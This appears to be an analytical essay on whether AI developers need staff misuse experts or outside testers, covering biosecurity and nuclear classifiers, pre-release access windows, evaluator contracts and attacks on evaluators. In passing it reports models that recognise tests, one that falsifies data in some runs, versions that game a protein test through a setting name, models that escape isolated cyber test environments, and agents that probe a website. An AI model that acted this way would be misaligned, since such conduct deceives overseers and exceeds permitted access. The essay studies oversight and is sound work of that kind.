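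### Deciding what to test and what counts as alarming

Before anyone tests a model, someone has to decide which attackers to worry about. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, focuses on people who would need a model's help for weeks or months and would ask it dozens of questions. It gives less attention to attackers who could get what they needed in one short session, though Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about this. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly every dangerous question. It chose these priorities itself, with some of the expertise coming from SecureBio, Deloitte and a Frontier Model Forum workshop.

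Someone also has to choose what to compare the model with. In earlier trials, Anthropic compared people who had Claude's help with people who had only the internet. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the model's help against the tools available in 2023. A comparison with the latest chatbots could have made a dangerous model seem to add little if those chatbots were dangerous too.

To interpret the red-teaming of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also needed a rule for drawing conclusions from experts' ratings, which ran from 0 to 4. It treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. For novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give the model a 4. With 15 experts, that meant at least five. The median was exactly 2, so a slightly stricter rule would have changed the result for known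 weapons.

OpenAI also seems to want this kind of judgment in-house. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes OpenAI's search for a "threat modeller" to identify and forecast catastrophic risks.

None of these decisions requires access to a model checkpoint, and an outside specialist could advise on all of them. The case for having experts on staff is that the company itself has to make and defend the decisions, and revise them when a new model makes them obsolete.

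### Knowing the versions and remembering past tests

Uplift trials and expert red-teaming take so long that a company may run them on only one snapshot. If it picks one much weaker than the final model, it can waste weeks of work and be falsely reassured. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the snapshot using automated test scores and "internal knowledge of the differences between snapshots".

This is a good reason to involve staff, though not necessarily biologists. The differences come from how the company trained each version, which an engineer may understand better. An outsider could also learn about them if the company shared enough information.

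Staff also learn which tests have stopped being useful. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped biology tests that could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones because Opus 4.5 had already done so well on them. It dropped another because its task descriptions and scoring had problems. It also asked red-teamers to score eight abilities where weaknesses had limited models in earlier rounds.

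Outside experts can also remember past tests. Some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview had also tested Opus 4.6 and could compare the two. The need to keep knowledge from one model to the next is therefore a reason to work with the same people repeatedly, which a long contract might achieve.

### Writing the rules that a classifier enforces

A classifier needs examples of what to block and what to allow, and in biology the two can look very similar. To test the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic used 25 questions that a biology expert had written to resemble what an attacker might ask. It disguised them with known jailbreaks to produce about 10,000 test examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

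Anthropic's classifiers blocked only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. Anthropic didn't expect them to block everything, because the test left out some clearly hazardous information. Someone who didn't know the test might consider the result a failure. In a trial where people planned an attack of the kind Anthropic was worried about, the classifiers blocked 100%.

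Blocking more attacks can also mean blocking more legitimate science. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of advanced biology test questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, so choosing those examples may well take longer than the computing.

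Much of this work continues after release. In its job advertisement *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, Anthropic asks for a PhD and at least five years' experience in weapons defense. The specialist would turn knowledge of chemistry into safety requirements, help engineers improve detection systems, look for violations in users' conversations, and respond quickly to dangerous requests. Anthropic doesn't mention early checkpoints, and they wouldn't help the specialist review conversations with a model that is already public.

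According to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had stopped several kinds of malicious activity, including research that could have led to biological weapons. Telling such research apart from ordinary biology probably takes a biologist, and Anthropic may not be allowed to share users' conversations with one outside the company.

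### Sensitive information and the release decision

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic redacted material that could help attackers from its public account of the Opus 4 safeguards, and it keeps the details of its threat models internal. This is only a modest argument for hiring experts as staff, because contractors can sign confidentiality agreements too, and Deloitte and SecureBio helped develop those threat models.

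The argument from release decisions is better, because test results often don't establish whether a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic as saying that it activated stronger protections for Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out" the danger was "not possible". Anthropic could activate them without showing that the model was dangerous, but someone had to judge that the evidence no longer showed it was safe.

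Later models made this harder. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" capable attackers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already meet a literal reading of this threshold, since they make such attackers more productive in general. It therefore looked for a much larger change, comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling its conclusion on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

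An outside expert can give an opinion on all of this, and may be more willing to say something unwelcome. But the company still needs someone who can tell its leaders whether that opinion is sound.

### Who does the expert probing

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, staff ran automated tests on several snapshots, while outside specialists did much of the expert probing. Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers. Outside experts also graded biologists' plans in one uplift trial.

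Some outside specialists didn't need access to the model. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given 57 people a task in which they analyze a small amount of laboratory data and then design RNA sequences that should work better. Anthropic ran the model on the same task and sent Dyno the results to grade.

The people with early and frequent access aren't always the people with the deepest knowledge. A company may need competent staff who can organize the testing more than it needs leading experts in-house. These staff have to know enough to recruit the right specialists, write a good scoring guide, choose a model snapshot, and notice when a confident answer is wrong. When outside experts disagree, as the chemists did about Mythos 5.1, the staff also have to work out why. Solid general training in biology might be enough for much of this.

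The evidence is incomplete, though, because companies describe their formal studies in far more detail than their staff's informal probing of new checkpoints, where early access matters most.

### The nuclear classifier

A company can't simply hire the knowledge it needs about nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of it secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reports that specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They later received Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic had unveiled that model in June, months before the article, so this was not early testing.

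Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the next steps. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier. The NNSA couldn't reveal everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so staff generated artificial conversations, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They then made improvements and repeated the process.

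Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, and was already using it on a limited share of conversations. In testing, the classifier labeled 96.2% of conversations correctly, caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful conversation. It missed 5.2% of the harmful conversations, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test set, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). The share is far lower in real use, because very few people ask a chatbot how to build a nuclear weapon.

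FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports just over 300 test prompts, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. On real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught these errors with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together.

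Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, has a more basic objection. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she calls the promise behind the classifier "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them. That is a good reason to doubt that the classifier prevents much danger. But a model might still help someone by organizing and explaining public information, and outsiders can't judge how much that would help without the classified details.

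The decisive expertise behind the classifier came from people outside Anthropic, who did much of their work on a released model. Anthropic's employees were still essential because they turned the list into software and could see real conversations that the NNSA couldn't.

Anthropic also tries to hire nuclear specialists. For its *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* role, it seeks deep knowledge of nuclear security, familiarity with NNSA programs and the ability to work with classified information. The successful applicant would build classifiers and contribute to assessments that inform release decisions. A former government scientist can't pass secrets to colleagues who aren't cleared to receive them, but can ask the government better questions and understand more of the answers.

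A company that relies on a partner risks losing that partner's help. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Anthropic could keep using the classifier if the partnership ended, but it would have trouble finding anyone else qualified to check an updated version.

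### Whether these tasks also depend on being early

People who think early access is the main reason to employ misuse experts can reasonably reply that most of these tasks are more useful when done early. A biologist who sets the cut-offs before the results arrive can't adjust them to suit the launch. If she tells engineers during training which kinds of requests look most dangerous, they have longer to build a classifier. Choosing between snapshots for a slow study makes sense only while there is still time to run the study. Even the release decision draws on earlier work, because Anthropic considers trends during training as well as the abilities of the release candidate.

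The company also describes its hiring in these terms. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that it had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse, and that a spokesperson said experts strengthen its defenses "before a model ever goes live". But that could mean any time from the first checkpoint to the night before launch. The openings also included an enforcement analyst for nuclear and radiological harms, who would probably work a good deal on models already in use.

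The reply also conflates starting work early with having early access to the model. A biologist can write a threat model, a scoring guide or a list of forbidden topics before training begins, and so can an outside contractor. Early access to the model matters for choosing snapshots, following trends and probing new abilities as they appear. It matters much less for setting cut-offs, and hardly at all for reviewing users' conversations.

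The main reason an expert matters therefore depends on her job. It may well be early access if she spends most of her time testing new checkpoints. It is probably something else if she is a chemist who writes a classifier's rules and investigates suspicious users, because her employer would still need her if every outside tester had the same access to the model.

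## How much time staff and outside testers have had before release

The argument for early access assumes that outsiders get a model late and for a short time, while staff have ample time with it. System cards and evaluators' reports give enough dates to check this for outsiders but very few dates for staff, though some evidence suggests that staff are rushed too.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is a useful list of these dates. It may contain mistakes, because miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and only spot-checked the results. But most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report. The figures for METR's access to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and for UK AISI's access to Opus 4.6, also match what METR and Anthropic published.

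### Early outside access to GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. OpenAI didn't say how long each expert had with the model, and someone recruited in August may have started testing much later.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers "various snapshots of the model at different stages of training" from early March to late June 2024. It released the model on May 13, so the testers had about ten weeks before release. They therefore had the kind of repeated access usually associated with staff.

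Both programs covered many kinds of risk, so only part of the work concerned weapons or cyberattacks. The GPT-4o dates cover the whole program, and any one tester may have taken part for only a few days. Still, OpenAI shared unfinished models with outsiders in 2024, so early outside access is possible.

That year, Google DeepMind's outside testers could send requests to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and six with o1-preview. It stopped testing three days before OpenAI released both models.

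### Access windows since 2025

The table lists misuse testers first, then evaluators of other risks, mainly autonomy (what a model can do without human help) and misalignment (behavior that its developer or user didn't intend). A dash marks a detail missing from miclchen's list or, for Astra, from OpenAI's system card.

| Model and release date | Tester | Risk tested | Version received | Length of access | Days before release that access began |
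|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24, 2025) | CAISI | Biology | — | 1 week | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | CAISI | Biology, cyber | — | 1 week | — |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | 28 at most |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3, 2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, two versions with safeguards | — | — |
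| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3, 2026) | Irregular | Cyber | — | — | — |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | Autonomy | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | Autonomy | — | About 1 week | — |
| o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | METR | Autonomy | — | 15 days | — |
| GPT-5 (Aug 7, 2025) | METR | Autonomy | Pre-release checkpoint | 3 weeks | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29, 2025) | UK AISI | Misalignment | Early snapshot | Under 1 week | 7 |
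| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Autonomy | Pre-release checkpoint | 2 weeks | 26 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24, 2025) | UK AISI | Misalignment | Pre-release snapshot | 8 days | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | UK AISI | Misalignment | Early snapshot | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | Apollo Research | Misalignment | Early checkpoint, then another | — | 12 |
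| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3, 2026) | Apollo Research | Misalignment | Near-final version | 3 days | — |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Nov 2026) | METR | Autonomy | Early checkpoint | In use by Sep 23 | Almost 49, or more |

Nine of the twelve testing windows with a stated length lasted eight days or less. The three known windows for misuse testers were all about a week long. That is about as long as the short window in the earlier example, which allowed one quick test-and-fix cycle and no uplift trial. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

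METR has had the longest periods of early access. It received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before release, which just meets the EU Code's example of enough time. But METR didn't assess misuse, including chemical and biological dangers. So the best-documented case of generous access shows that a company can give an outside tester four weeks, but not that any biologist has had that long.

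The time developers have to act on test results before release also matters. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, six days before release. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended around November 20, which left Anthropic about four days, including a weekend. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on April 9, and OpenAI released the model later that month, at most three weeks afterward.

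Outside testers can also receive an early version of a model only shortly before release. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and UK AISI got an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. By then, the companies had probably moved on to newer versions. Like staff, these testers had an unfinished model, but they had little chance to influence how the companies finished it.

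Microsoft's AI Red Team, which falls between staff and outsiders, spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. This shows that a company can give repeated access to people it doesn't employ, at least when it has close business ties with their employer. It isn't evidence of independent access, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

### What testers couldn't finish

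Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. That left at most eight working days before launch, and miclchen notes that Apollo actually had less time than that. Apollo saw no extreme misbehavior, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card.

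Apollo had a similar problem with Astra. It had three days with the model and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found weren't strong evidence either way, partly because it had so little time and partly because Astra so often recognized the tests. UK AISI also had little time with Astra and, according to OpenAI, couldn't finish testing whether the model could evade monitoring during longer tasks.

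A short window is a bigger problem when experts have to judge the answers, as they did in some of SecureBio's work on Astra. In one task about getting around the screening of DNA orders, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice. Because OpenAI doesn't state how long SecureBio had, outsiders can't tell whether another week would have helped.

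### How much time staff have

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for both its own staff and outside testers. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had "just days" for recent evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and that people involved said testing was now less thorough and had too few resources. They believed OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors.

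Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the time it saved by automating tests. Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and grade, but a weaker one for the misuse tests at the center of the complaint, which need custom datasets and outside experts. In those tests, OpenAI would train a model further on specialist data to see how much biological help it could give. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires this extra training, and that it follows best practices and documents what it does.

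The newspaper's account probably doesn't describe every tester's experience. OpenAI's system card for o3 states that METR's work took 15 days, while METR counted three weeks. Staff who had a few days for a formal evaluation may have been using earlier versions for much longer. But such a short evaluation would still weaken the case for staff experts, because access to a model is of limited use to a biologist who has no time to test it properly.

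Anthropic's Opus 4.6 allows the best comparison of staff and outside testers on a single model. Staff tested multiple snapshots throughout training, while UK AISI had one early snapshot for three working days. But staff were short of time too. Anthropic reports that they used the model itself to debug the tests, analyze results and fix problems "under time pressure", and warns that teams on such tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

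Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days, with gaps of 56 and 73 days. These gaps don't measure how long staff had to test each model, because staff can start testing one model before the company releases another. But the same specialists may have to test a new model while they finish reports on the last one, which helps explain the pressure on them. Anthropic also describes testing multiple snapshots of Opus 4.5, so a single launch can involve more than one round of tests.

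OpenAI's account of Astra gives a few running times. The company's security experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. A similar test on an operating system also took 12 hours. Astra's work took only 53 hours in total, though this leaves out preparation and the experts' checks. An outside team with the right tools and enough computing power might fit such a test into a week.

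This example weakens the argument that cyber experts need to be on staff to have enough time to test models. As models do more of the work themselves, an expert may need fewer days to learn what the models can do. Biology is different for now because uplift trials still take weeks.

OpenAI's staff also tested unfinished versions of Astra on biology tasks. In one, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some of these versions had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would bind. OpenAI is retiring the test partly for this reason. An outsider who received only the final version could easily have missed the flaw.

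A company can also give its staff more time when a result worries it, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. Outside testers and staff biologists can ask for a delay but can't order one, though the biologists are closer to the people who can.

Wide internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before the model was announced. This gap is still the clearest public sign of how long staff have with a model. It shows how long the model was available inside the company, but not how long misuse experts spent testing it.

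### What the dates leave out

Published accounts often omit how long outside testers had before release. For Astra, OpenAI names SecureBio and Irregular and mentions four private red-teaming firms, but doesn't state how long any of them had. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but doesn't state how long METR had access.

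These gaps could make access periods look shorter or longer than they were. Evaluators have a good reason to mention a short window, since it limits what they can conclude, while a company may prefer to publicize a long one. The list by miclchen includes only models with a specific or approximate figure for length of access, so it may not represent the industry as a whole.

Testers may also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. They may need the first days to get their tools running, or the access period may include a weekend when nobody is working. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

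A tester with three days and plenty of computing power may learn more about rare behavior than one with three weeks and a strict limit on requests. During its three days with Astra, Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times and found that the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. A tester limited to 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of missing the behavior.

More testing time can't solve every problem. METR argued that a developer's training might simply teach models to hide bad behavior from monitoring, and that evaluators can't rule this out with a traditional test before release because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

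Much less is public about how much time staff have had. No developer is known to publish a log of how many hours its experts spend testing each model, which checkpoints they use, or how soon they start. Phrases such as "throughout the training process" could describe a biologist who probes the model every day or an automated test that runs once a month. Figures for computing power reveal little about how long testing took. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming for Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. A cluster with the power of 10,000 A100s could finish that in 20 hours.

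### Whether access is getting shorter

Outside testers probably get less time before release now than they did with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact, because the early figures cover whole programs with many testers, while most of the later ones cover a single organization's work. But a tester who joined the GPT-4o program in March 2024 could see several versions over two months, and the later figures for misuse testers all show far less access.

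Testing windows have shown no steady trend since 2025. METR had 7 days to test OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 15 for o3, about 21 for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. UK AISI's access seems to have declined, though this covers only four models and the window grew between the first two.

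The three known testing windows for misuse testers barely changed, at seven, seven and eight days. All three fell between November 2025 and April 2026, so they don't show what has happened since. They also don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or the newest Gemini models.

Short testing windows may matter less when the same outsiders test one model after another. OpenAI's four red-teaming firms have worked on several launches and know its policies and safeguards, so they probably need less time to get started. But that experience doesn't give them more time with a new model or earlier access to it.

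The clearest exception to the usual late start is METR, which was using an early checkpoint of Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, almost seven weeks before release. That same month, news broke that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which had no access before release. The length of a testing window therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular tester and agreement, even within one company.

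## What delays outside access: contracts, security and government limits

Outside evaluators can get access early, as METR did with Mythos 5.2. A company can shorten some delays by preparing earlier, especially those from contracts and technical setup. It has less control over attacks on an evaluator's systems, and very little over a government order.

### What a contract has to settle

An outside evaluator has to agree on terms with the company before using an unreleased model, while a staff biologist signs her contract once, when she joins. The two sides must agree on what the evaluator has to keep secret, who can approve its public report or cut material from it, and who is liable if a tester leaks a checkpoint or a test damages somebody else's computers. They also have to decide who pays for the work and where the evaluator stores the model's answers, which in biology may include instructions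 for making a pathogen.

Payment needn't take long to settle. Anthropic pays METR nothing for its current work inside the company, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI.

Publication is harder, because the evaluator wants to report its findings and the company wants to protect its secrets. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit reports to companies for approval. It got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't block the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information or leave the pilot without a public announcement. METR sent them a draft as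 notice a week before publication. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged.

By October 2026, Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's new assessments. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

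The terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR had seen that evidence and could tell readers how much its conclusions depended on it.

A strong right to redact may speed up access, since a company that can remove secrets from the report has less reason to hide them from the evaluator. That works well for a biologist who mainly wants the company to fix a problem, but less well for the public, which has to take more of her conclusions on trust.

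### How long the agreements take

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the best-dated case. The project's lead joined on January 12, 2026, and the report came out on May 19.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---:|
| From the lead's arrival to the start of the assessment | January 12 to February 16 | 35 days |
| Assessment of the models | February 16 to March 16 | 28 days |
| From the end of the assessment to publication | March 16 to May 19 | 64 days |

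The tasks included negotiating contracts, on which the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR. The negotiations may have taken up much of the first 35 days, but they may also have started earlier or continued during the assessment, so 35 days is only a rough guide to how long they took. METR was also dealing with four companies and had no template to follow. A second round, tentatively planned for late 2026, should be quicker.

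The longest stage, nine weeks, came after the assessment. METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote a public report of more than 300 pages. This stage delayed the public findings but not METR's access to the models. An evaluator who finds something dangerous can warn the company long before the public report is ready.

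Few other cases have public dates. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after "months of talks". Anthropic had released the model by June, and the US government restricted foreign access to it for part of that time, so contract terms may explain little of the wait.

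Comparable timetables for biosecurity firms and national laboratories are hard to find, so there is little public evidence that contracts cause long delays for misuse testers. Such delays may still be common but unreported, because neither companies nor evaluators who hope for more work have much reason to publicize a slow negotiation.

### One-off contracts, standing agreements and new employees

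A standing agreement lets an evaluator test one model after another on the same terms. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-off contract takes 35 days to negotiate, a standing agreement takes 60, and recruiting and vetting an employee takes 90. Suppose also that an outside evaluator needs three days to set up its tools for each model, while the employee needs no setup. Each additional model then adds 38 days of delay under one-off contracts, three under a standing agreement, and none with an employee.

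| Models tested | New contract for each model | Standing agreement | New employee |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 38 | 63 | 90 |
| 2 | 76 | 66 | 90 |
| 3 | 114 | 69 | 90 |

With these figures, a one-off contract is the fastest way to get an expert's help with a single model, and hiring is the slowest. By the third model, one-off contracts are the slowest option. Repeated negotiation would be a particular problem for a company that releases models quickly. A 35-day negotiation would have taken up more than half of the 56 days between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

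The company can also negotiate a standing agreement before it has a new model to test, so that the 60 days don't delay testing. A staff expert's contractual advantage is mostly that her agreement already covers future models, and an outside firm's agreement can cover them too.

Anthropic's recent dealings with METR suggest that a developer and an evaluator can arrange access quickly once they know each other. Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and had started giving METR employee-like access by October 15, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That took about six weeks at most, but METR had spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was still in "early discussions" with others. Each new organization probably needs its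 own negotiation, even if a template shortens it.

Better terms don't automatically apply to work already under way. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

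A standing agreement doesn't guarantee more time with a model either. CAISI has a partnership with Anthropic to test models before release, as Axios' *Scoop* notes, but it had only a week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To secure more time, an agreement would also have to specify when outsiders receive checkpoints.

### Attacks on evaluators

Companies also worry that an outsider will lose control of the model or of information about it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, studied this problem with Google's support and input from 39 experts. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), concludes that developers restrict access out of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The experts included people from AI companies, so the study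 is reasonable evidence that these concerns matter to developers. It doesn't measure how many days of testing evaluators lose as a result.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. METR has since described incidents involving the last two. In an August 2026 post, METR (2026) reported the theft of an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an AI-written app silently switched off its login check, and the attacker got the key by asking an agent for it.

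Over three weeks in March, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone. METR was also accustomed to heavy usage and strange errors because it often ran large tests on unreleased models. METR's internal restrictions limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

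In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished test data accessible, including some from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never reached any sensitive data.

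While METR investigated the attack, it shut down nearly all its public-facing services and switched off internal access to sensitive data. An evaluator with only one week of access could lose much of that week to a similar shutdown, even if the attackers got nothing. METR has since hired a security lead, increased monitoring and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Smaller organizations may find these precautions hard to afford.

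These risks matter more for misuse testing than for most other outside work. METR ranks access to unreleased models, and to models without safeguards, in the second most sensitive of its four categories. A biologist needs these versions to find out early what a model can do. But a criminal who stole a key to a helpful-only checkpoint could get the help that the company was trying to prevent.

Some of the usual precautions also make repeated testing harder. Hurel and colleagues list time-bound access among their security principles for developers, but an outsider who tests every checkpoint needs access for months. A company could issue a separate, short-lived key for each checkpoint. If it agrees on the procedure in advance, renewing the key should take little time.

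Employee-like access removes more of the risk. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic use the company's laptops and internal systems, so a checkpoint can stay inside the company, and hackers who break into METR's own servers are less likely to find it. But an evaluator's secret tests may then have to run on the company's computers. SecureBio, for instance, would need some assurance that the company couldn't copy its private tasks.

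OpenAI has tightened the protection of its checkpoints, which may also affect its own misuse experts. Good security usually means giving employees only the access their work requires. If a staff biologist has to request permission for every new checkpoint, she loses some of the advantage of same-day access. She will probably still get permission sooner than an outsider, because the company has already vetted her and her manager can explain why she needs it.

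### Tests that reached the open internet

Outside testing can also go wrong when no attacker is involved. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the internet during supposedly closed cyber evaluations. It halted all its cyber evaluations the day it saw transcripts suggesting this, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products. Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra, was Anthropic's partner in the evaluations and began its own investigation.

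Anthropic planned tighter controls over outside partners' test environments and more monitoring of transcripts and network activity, and it later resumed outside cyber evaluations. Such controls should make testing safer, but partners may need longer to set up each test if the company has to inspect the environment first. Reusing an approved environment for several models would avoid repeating most of that work.

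Anthropic's own staff also lost testing time, because the company paused all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar incidents in October 2026, during an evaluation by another outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Agents searched the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Such incidents give a company a legitimate reason to check an outsider's test environment before handing over a model without safeguards. The company has less reason to delay tests in which a biologist only asks questions of a model that has no access to other computers.

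### The US export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. Axios describes the order as voluntary and says it explicitly avoids a licensing system. Giving the US government early access needn't delay access for anyone else, though a company with little time before a launch may deal with the government first.

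The administration took a much stricter approach to Anthropic the same month. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would be subject to export controls covering every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic confirmed that it had cut off all customers to comply, and called the order a misunderstanding.

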